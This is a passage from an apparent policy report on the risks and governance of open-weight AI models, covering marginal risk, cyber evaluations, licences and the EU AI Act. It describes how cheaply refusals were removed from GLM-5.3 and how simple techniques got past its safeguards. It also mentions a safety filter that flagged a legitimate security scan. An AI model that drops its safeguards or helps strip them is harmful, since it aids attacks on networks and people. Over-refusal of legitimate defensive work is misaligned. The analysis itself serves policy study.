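| Password locks | Users can't retrain the model | Good answers without the password | About 7 billion | A few demonstrations often undo the lock |
| LOCKET | Users send text only | Willingness to perform a feature | 7–8 billion, with a check at 70 billion | Retraining can restore the feature |
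| Capability gating | Users see outputs only | Network capacity, by user | 1.7 billion | No acceptable computer security setting on the main model; fails if users change the weights |

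## How much risk deployer control adds

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what already existed. An open-weight model that only does what people can already do easily adds little danger, even if its test results look alarming. The same reasoning applies to restrictions on a single deployment. Locking the code function in a hospital's model prevents little harm if an administrator with a grudge can run an equally capable model at home.

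### Marginal risk and its baselines

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for analysing marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat model.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
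4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the research insufficient to establish how much risk open models add beyond that of older technologies. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse had often studied different steps. For example, one person may show that a model explains a dangerous procedure (step 4) and another may reply that textbooks explain it too (step 2), and both can be right.

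The answer also depends on the baseline, which can be either closed models or the tools people had before. Suppose criminals succeed in 2% of attempted break-ins with ordinary tools, in 3% with a hosted model that sometimes refuses or bans them, and in 5% with an equally capable model on their own server. The private model's marginal risk over ordinary tools has two parts:

*R*(private) − *R*(tools) = [*R*(private) − *R*(hosted)] + [*R*(hosted) − *R*(tools)]

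With these invented figures, deployer control adds 2 of the 3 percentage points. The other 1 comes from the model's ability, which would be available even if nobody had released any weights. Few studies separate the two. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations of open-weight models don't systematically compare the models with any baseline.

### A criminal group with a private coding model

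Suppose five criminals want to break into companies' networks, lock the files and demand payment. They have some technical skill, $50,000 and a few months. They rent a server under a plausible company name and run a coding model that someone else has modified so that it no longer refuses requests.

The risk is already high, because ransomware groups were active before language models could write useful code, and criminals can buy stolen access to hosted models. Existing defences include software updates, backups, network monitoring and police work. Hosted services add filters and account bans, which deployers avoid by running a model privately.

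Private control would give a criminal group a tool that no provider could monitor or cut off during an attack. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most cybercrime, so the larger change would come from private agents that help with many tasks. Criminals could supervise teams of agents that break into a network and spread through it. This is a forecast, but Saxe points to Anthropic's reports of similar operations that used hosted models.

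A lower price would matter less to this group. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with $50,000 can afford to attack a few dozen targets with any of these models, but the cheapest would make it practical to attack thousands.

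Updates and backups still work when an AI model carries out the attack, but defenders may have less time. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten this delay without the deployer's cooperation.

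The main uncertainties are how often hosted services would have stopped the group and whether test results carry over to actively defended networks.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to estimate the added risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of a misuser and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For computer security, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

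The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of capability in both fields. gpt-oss increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models slightly at most. OpenAI reported that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

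The study tested a stronger attack than most misusers could carry out, because few could match OpenAI's training software and staff. But its comparison with o3 measures only ability and doesn't account for access. A misuser could reach o3 only through a service with filters and account bans, whereas the altered gpt-oss would answer anything. A weaker model that answers every request can therefore add risk when a stronger one would refuse. The comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, since a misuser could alter those as well.

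Comparing each release with earlier ones can also justify a long series of small increases in risk. If ten releases each raise a misuser's chance of success by one percentage point, each adds little to the one before, but together they add ten points. Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison at the time of release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, and suggest explicit triggers for evaluating the change in risk. They would reserve the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models.

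OpenAI's gpt-oss study is now mainly of historical interest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on computer security. Both closed models came out after the study, so its finding gives no reassurance about the strongest open-weight models of late 2026.

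### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the lab held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could, without human help, build sophisticated exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against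 Claude models with their safeguards on.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the detailed results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Chance could explain differences this small. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on the second test. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

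CAISI's assessment, which Vonk also describes, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on security. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the Chrome test, where the best US result was 100%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, so its percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The two conclusions are compatible, because Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

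Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. Even an individual might be able to pay $1,200, but most misusers wouldn't need to, because altered copies were online within days of the model's release.

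These tests also roughly measure how much control of the weights adds. The 64% figure came from a text-only technique, which might also work on a hosted copy of GLM-5.3. Changing the weights raised the figure to 100%, an increase of 36 percentage points. Control of the weights adds more when the developer's safeguards are better. Claude refused under the text-only technique, for example, so a misuser would probably gain much more from controlling its weights.

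Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, as Vonk points out, and it benefits if readers conclude that closed models are safer. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model on security up to that time.

### What a few months are worth

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, expresses a common view that if an open-weight model will soon match a dangerous closed one, keeping the closed one from the public only delays misuse. On this view, the delay lasts as many months as the open-weight model lags behind.

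Estimates of that lag vary. The table includes several from the research group Epoch AI, collected on its *Open-weight models* page, and Raschka's figure from December.

| Source and date | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Computer security | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
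| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 | Computer security | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

Most of the 2026 estimates fall between 3 and 7 months, with no clear trend, and they conflict on whether the lag is longer for computer security than for general ability. The measured lag depends as much on the tests as on the field. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train their models on material close to the public questions. If so, the shorter estimates overstate open-weight models' abilities and understate how long a restriction lasts.

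Open-weight models also catch up with closed models sooner on individual skills than on whole attacks. On 70 short security tasks set by AISI, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations of this kind.

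Hardware requirements add a further delay. GLM-5.3 needs a data-centre server, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay a lone individual with a gaming computer longer than a criminal group that can rent a server.

Defenders can use those months too. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, the share still open after a lag of *L* months is 2^(−*L*/2). Attackers would then find 25% of the flaws still open after a four-month lag and about 9% after a seven-month lag.

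Real progress could be slower, since flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. The Firefox result also shows that a published fix can help attackers until users install it. These are reasons to use the months well, but they don't make a restriction pointless. The argument from the lag also depends on some developer publishing the matching weights. Z.ai's delay lasted only two weeks, but it shows that a developer can choose to wait.

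### From test scores to harm

A model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without helping anybody cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work requires practical skill as well as knowledge, and a novice may not notice a mistake that a written answer can't correct.

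The trial is much better evidence about laboratory work than a multiple-choice test, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. If 5% of unaided novices finished a task and AI help doubled that to 10%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would probably not detect the difference. The models also date from mid-2025, about the same time as those in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. A result for novices also doesn't establish how much a model would help Zhang's radicalised graduate, who already has laboratory skills.

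The result does not apply well to computer security, where a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without needing a person with laboratory skills. Attackers there face other obstacles, such as staff watching for intruders. AISI's simulated networks have no such staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

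Real attacks would be the most direct evidence. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, but it does so only slightly, because investigators rarely learn which model a criminal used. If there was a 50% chance that someone had used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack by then, and a 20% chance that such an attack would already have been publicly traced to it, the absence of any report should reduce the 50% only to about 44%. A year without a report would be more informative, provided investigators were looking.

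The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. It illustrates the danger with two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

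An attack that matched such predictions would not by itself show that open weights had added risk. Investigators would need to find out whether the attackers ran the model privately, whether they had altered it, and whether a hosted model would have refused their requests. Attackers who used a private model only for tasks any hosted service would have performed would have gained secrecy but no new ability.

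### Benefits of private deployment

The decision to release a model depends on its benefits as well as the risk it adds. AISI, which tests open-weight models for danger, also lists their benefits. Deployers can keep their data away from the developer, adapt the model to a particular task, and pay only for computing. No supplier can change or withdraw the model, so a hospital that has tested its dose calculations can keep running the exact version it tested.

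Some research requires access to model weights. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on them, and Zloczower and colleagues needed models they could modify to test defences against tampering. Kapoor and colleagues list competition, innovation and a wider distribution of decision-making power as further benefits of open weights, with some caveats.

Defenders benefit as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that separate evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help it defend itself. It also describes a similar case in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged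 a request from the author's team to scan a program called OpenWorker for security flaws. Filters that look only at the request have difficulty distinguishing defenders from attackers, since both ask where the flaws are.

These benefits, like the risks, should be compared with what is possible without open-weight models. A hospital might get enough privacy from a contract or from a trusted execution environment on a rented machine. Large software companies might get security help through a programme like the one for Mythos Preview. A small team responding to an attack may have no time to apply, so an open-weight model adds more for it than for a large company with vetted access.

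Deployers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware gain independence from suppliers, but this also removes outside oversight. A hospital can keep using its model because no supplier can switch it off, and a ministry that uses a model to sort citizens by loyalty has the same protection.

### Unauthorised use that harms nobody

Marginal risk is a poor guide to unauthorised use. If a hospital limits a model to diagnosis and a clerk uses it to write a harmless script, the marginal risk is zero, because the script hurts no one and the clerk could have got it elsewhere. The hospital may still object because the clerk broke its rule on how the model may be used.

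An unauthorised use can even reduce harm. Suppose staff get 2% of dose calculations wrong by hand, and an unapproved calculator that the model wrote gets 1% wrong. The calculator lowers the risk to patients, but the staff didn't know that when they adopted it, because nobody had tested it. Marginal risk measures only the outcome, but a rule about authorisation also governs how people make decisions before they know it.

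Comparing with alternatives is more useful for estimating commercial losses. Suppose a developer charges $20,000 a year for the coding function and ten hospitals use it without paying. If eight of them would otherwise have used a free model and the other two would have paid, the developer loses $40,000 a year rather than $200,000. A developer that wants to protect this income has to consider how good the free models are as well as how strong its lock is.

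## Licences, law and responsibility

A developer that loses $40,000 a year because two hospitals use its coding function without paying could sue them if it had an enforceable contract and knew who they were. The provider of a hosted service usually has a contract and knows who its customers are, because they accept terms when they open an account and every request passes through machines the provider controls. A developer that publishes its weights may have no enforceable contract and may not know who is using them. The deployer is then the only party who could have prevented the misuse, and everyone else has to rely on the law to hold the deployer to account.

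### Forbidding, detecting and punishing

A rule against misuse needs someone with the authority to set it, someone to detect violations and someone to penalise them. The provider of a hosted chatbot can do all three, since it writes the terms, reads the logs and closes the accounts. When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, different parties hold these powers.

| Use of the hospital's server | Who can forbid it | Who might notice | Who can punish it |
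|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's harmless script | Hospital | Hospital, if it keeps logs | Hospital, as employer |
| Unapproved tool that ranks patients | Hospital, regulator | Doctors, patients, inspectors | Hospital, regulator, civil courts |
| Administrator's malware | Hospital, legislature | Victims, police | Criminal courts |
| Hospital's sale of coding help | Developer, by contract | A customer or former employee | Civil courts, if the contract is valid |

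How much a rule deters people depends on all the stages together. A deployer's expected penalty is roughly

P(someone notices) × P(a penalty follows) × size of the penalty

Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of noticing the hospital's sales, a 50% chance of winning in court, and a claim worth $200,000. The hospital's expected penalty is only $2,000. Stricter licence terms would hardly help, because they don't make the developer more likely to notice.

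### What the licences forbid

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. The study found an explicit licence for 85% of them, but an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, for only 21.2%. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which put almost no conditions on use, covered 61.4%.

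The table compares the terms of some well-known models.

| Model | Licence | Where the limits on use appear | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own | In a policy that is part of the licence | No military use; Llama 3.2 users may not enable functions that Meta disabled |
| Gemma | Google's own | In a separate policy | Users are responsible for outputs |
| DeepSeek's main models | DeepSeek's own | In an attachment to the licence | Smaller distilled versions use the MIT licence plus the terms of the model they started from |
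| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | In a policy that the licence and model cards don't mention | The policy and the licence may conflict |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy | Users must obey the law |
| BLOOM | A "responsible AI" licence | In the licence | No surveillance, disinformation, human rights abuses or medical advice |

None of these terms excludes programming, which is one of the main uses of such models. The Llama 3.2 clause comes closest to protecting an excluded function. It bans removing safety measures or enabling "functionality disabled by Meta" (quoted in Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). If Meta released a model with a locked coding function, a hospital that broke the lock would breach this clause. So would a researcher who broke it to test whether the lock worked, because the clause makes no exception for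 good-faith research.

BLOOM's terms would suit the hospital badly because they forbid medical advice, the hospital's main purpose, and allow the clerk's script. A developer that writes one licence for everybody can't anticipate the limits each deployment needs, so a hospital that wants a coding limit has to set it in its own policy or in a contract with a supplier.

Developers that want to call a release open source can't restrict what people use it for. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software bars licences from restricting use in any "field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. One aim was to stop licences from shutting out commercial users. Restrictions would also be hard to follow in a product that combines hundreds of components, because its users would have to obey each component's list of prohibited uses.

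Supporters of responsible AI licences accept this drawback because they consider some uses too harmful to allow. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early argument for such licences, cites fears of deepfakes and mass-produced fake news.

Some developers try to limit how their model is used by publishing a use policy next to an open-source licence. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, doesn't require anyone to accept it, and lists all the conditions for passing the model on, which leaves no room for further limits.

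### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most of these terms would hold up in a US court. Their argument starts with copyright licences, which permit what copyright would otherwise forbid and so have little force if there is no copyright. US copyright law protects the work of human authors, but training sets a model's billions of weights automatically. Weights may also be purely functional, which would be another reason to deny them protection. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, similarly describes weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions, so they fit neither copyright nor patent law well.

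A contract can work without copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, but someone who finds a copy elsewhere may never see them. Terms often get lost as models spread. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 93.4% of model repositories had no licence file, and that only 5.75% of the traced links from models to applications preserved the model's notices. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a related problem, in which someone publishes a new version of a model under a licence that omits the original's limits on use.

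Even a deployer who clicked "I agree" might have a defence, because US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence inside a software box because it considered a contract between two parties different from copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions, because the claim was about copying, which copyright law already covers.

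Computer-crime law probably wouldn't prohibit removing a model's refusals. Some scholars have suggested that doing so could count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch, because a developer that publishes the weights has already given people access to the whole model.

They also point out that, as of late 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although many people had used image generators to make intimate images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models in this way, but as a public authority enforcing a statute.

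Henderson and Lemley accept, however, that narrow, specific terms against harmful uses could be enforceable, especially against someone who actually agreed to them. Terms can also work without a court. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects companies to comply because breaking the terms carries legal risk, and a hospital with a legal department would probably comply for this reason. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, warn that suppliers' terms could settle disputes over AI governance before legislators do. This is more plausible for a hosted service, because its supplier can cut a customer off.

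Even a hosted service can fail to form a contract with its users. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* discusses a case in which a US court found no contract between xAI and a plaintiff who had made an account for its chatbot, Grok, and used it repeatedly. A developer would have a harder time proving agreement with someone who copied a model file from a third party and never had an account.

Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models, with the use policy built in. This would remove the conflict with Apache 2.0 and make the limits on use easier to find. It wouldn't make breaches easier to detect, and it wouldn't stop criminals, who disregard licences.

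California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer that licenses a covered system to make the licensee keep a hidden label on generated content. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the label, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the model is open-weight, the licensee still has a working copy after the licence is revoked.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses are wrong. A statute binds people who never accepted any terms, and a public authority can enforce it even when the developer has no commercial reason to sue.

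### Changing a system's purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
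3. changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the change makes it high-risk.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, summarises the ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties as white-labelling, substantial modification and repurposing. Repurposing means using the same software for a different job, so it doesn't require any change to the model.

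The original provider then has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence such as "not for ranking patients" can therefore relieve the provider of the duty to hand over documents, even if the provider couldn't enforce that sentence as a contract term. This leaves the hospital with less information about the system it has repurposed.

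Different rules apply to modifying a general-purpose model than to modifying a system built on it. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider when the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

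Hardly anyone who removes a model's safeguards would meet that test. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, so the threshold would be about 700,000 hours on similar hardware, which would cost $2.1 million at $3 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. The test is reasonable for identifying who has in effect made a new model, but computation is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model.

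### Open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for open-source releases. One covers AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties. The other frees providers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The exemption for models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters the model uses at once, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model such as Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters at a time, would pass that threshold after about 32 trillion training tokens.

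De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, objects that the Act leaves "free and open-source" unclear. A strict reading that requires training data would exclude most open-weight models from the exemption, while a loose reading might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. Article 53 partly resolves this for models. To qualify for the exemption, a model must have public weights, public information about its architecture and use, and a licence that allows people to use, modify and share it, but its training data doesn't have to be public.

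De Gregorio's other point is harder to answer: a duty on developers to limit access or monitor use can't constrain deployers once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows for this problem. It encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

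### The hospital in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (summarised by the law firm Cooley) amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk duties, so the rules most relevant to the hospital don't apply yet.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | Apply; two new bans took effect on 2 December |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Apply; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
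| Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a user is talking to an AI | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, it is illegal to sell such systems, put them into service or use them. The bans address a well-documented misuse of open-weight image models, but the authorities still have to find the people who run these models in private.

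Suppose the hospital bought an assistant to summarise notes, and a programmer uses it to build the tool that ranks patients. If the tool sorts emergency patients and the hospital adopts it, the use falls under Annex III, and Article 25 makes the hospital the provider. The duties would start in December 2027. If the tool counts as a medical device, they would probably start in August 2028, the date Garrigues, another law firm, gives for AI in regulated products. Medical device law and ordinary negligence law apply in the meantime.

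If the hospital instead built the whole system around downloaded weights, it was the provider from the start and Article 25 changes little. Either way, the hospital has to recognise that its new tool is high-risk, and if it never checks, it may be breaking the law without any outsider knowing.

The clerk's script doesn't make the hospital a provider of a high-risk system, so the script remains a matter for the employer. The administrator's malware is a crime under other laws. Selling coding help isn't a high-risk use either, though the hospital may have to tell its customers that they are dealing with an AI. The Act therefore helps most with the ranking tool, where a well-meaning organisation needs a rule requiring it to test the tool before using it.

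Victims may also want compensation. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of the liability for foreseeable harm, an idea it takes from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Distributor liability would give victims a defendant they can find, but it would also make distributors pay for acts they couldn't prevent after release. A fair rule would therefore have to depend on what a distributor could have tested or withheld beforehand.

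### Hosting sites

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can delete files without going to court. Their content policies are conditions for using their servers, so they don't have to prove that anyone owns a copyright in a file before removing it. Tse and colleagues see these sites as the natural place for identity checks and access controls once a developer has released its weights.

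A hosting site judges a model mainly by its file, its description and the account that uploaded it. This is why Hugging Face could remove an altered GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, yet leave similar models online. An uploader can avoid attention by writing a blander description. Tse and colleagues add that re-uploaded versions don't reliably carry over the original's limits on use.

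Removing a model's weights from websites achieves little after the model has spread. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted the weights of Llama. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests. Removal works better against an altered model that few people have downloaded yet.

### The House report on Chinese models

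On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The main examples in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

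The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the US later spent billions of dollars replacing. It argues that models will be harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. It also worries that a model reflects the priorities of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing, and that its behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

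In this threat model, the adversary is the developer or its government, and the deployer is a potential victim. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own server has good reason to test it, filter it and log what it does. When the deployer is the one misusing the model, the model's country of origin matters much less than its abilities.

The report also describes misuse by deployers, citing breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are more direct evidence of harm than a benchmark, but they don't establish that the attacker ran the model privately, because DeepSeek also offers hosted access.

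The committees' remedies suit the concern about origin better. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. A separate bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The ban would help protect federal contractors from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but ransomware groups would ignore it, and a strong American open-weight model would give them another tool.

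### Checks before release

After release, a developer can't choose who uses its model, so Tse and colleagues put most of its responsibilities before that point. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, asks developers to:

- estimate, before training, how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards;
- attack the finished model as a skilled misuser would, including by changing its weights;
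- give auditors full access to the weights and internal activity;
- compare the results with existing open and closed models;
- repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model or the way people will get it.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Release the weights |
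| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict the release or carry it out in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

The assessment weighs three sources of danger (where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do) against society's ability to withstand the harm. Open weights weaken control over where the model runs and who uses it, so the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities than it would for a closed model.

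It gives no formula for combining these factors and leaves room for developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. Society's resilience is especially hard to use as a test, because the same weights become available on the same day in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and in one that doesn't. A cautious developer would have to plan for the less prepared country.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if it finds a serious problem. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights last. The earlier stages give the developer a chance to see how people try to misuse the model and to repair its safeguards, and they give defenders time to prepare. These benefits depend on the developer being willing to cancel the final stage.

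The staged release of GLM-5.3 provided extra time but did not make the safeguards last. Altered copies appeared online within days of the weights' release. Z.AI helped write the framework and benefits commercially from open releases, so outside reviewers should check how it applies the zones to its own models.

According to the framework, developers have little control after releasing a model. Watermarks can help investigators trace a model or its outputs, but a determined deployer can remove them. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the remaining measures are outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software or controlling dangerous materials.

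### The case against restriction

Restrictions on open weights leave more power with the companies that keep their weights closed. Henderson and Lemley worry about AI becoming concentrated in a few companies that already control much of the flow of information. Such a company could withdraw a model, raise its price or decide which medical questions it answers. Open weights limit this power, but less for the largest models, because only well-funded organisations can run them.

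Compliance also costs small developers and deployers proportionally more. A $200,000 assessment is 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $1 million. De Gregorio argues that broad liability rules favour closed models, because developers of open models can't see or control what others do with them. Tse and colleagues add that people who speak less common languages or have poor internet connections may depend on models that others can adapt and run locally.

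National rules also have limited reach. De Gregorio points out that the AI Act applies to any model available in the EU, including one that a foreign developer uploads to Hugging Face. But a developer with no staff, assets or customers in Europe has little reason to fear a fine. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access, on its own, would move the problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

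These objections are strong against a general ban on open weights, which would burden every small user and still leave foreign models online. They are weaker against mandatory testing for the few models near the frontier. Very few developers can afford to train such a model, and most of them want customers in large markets, which gives regulators some leverage. A small hospital that downloads the model would pay nothing for the test. Stopping a developer that refuses to take part would still require the cooperation of its government.
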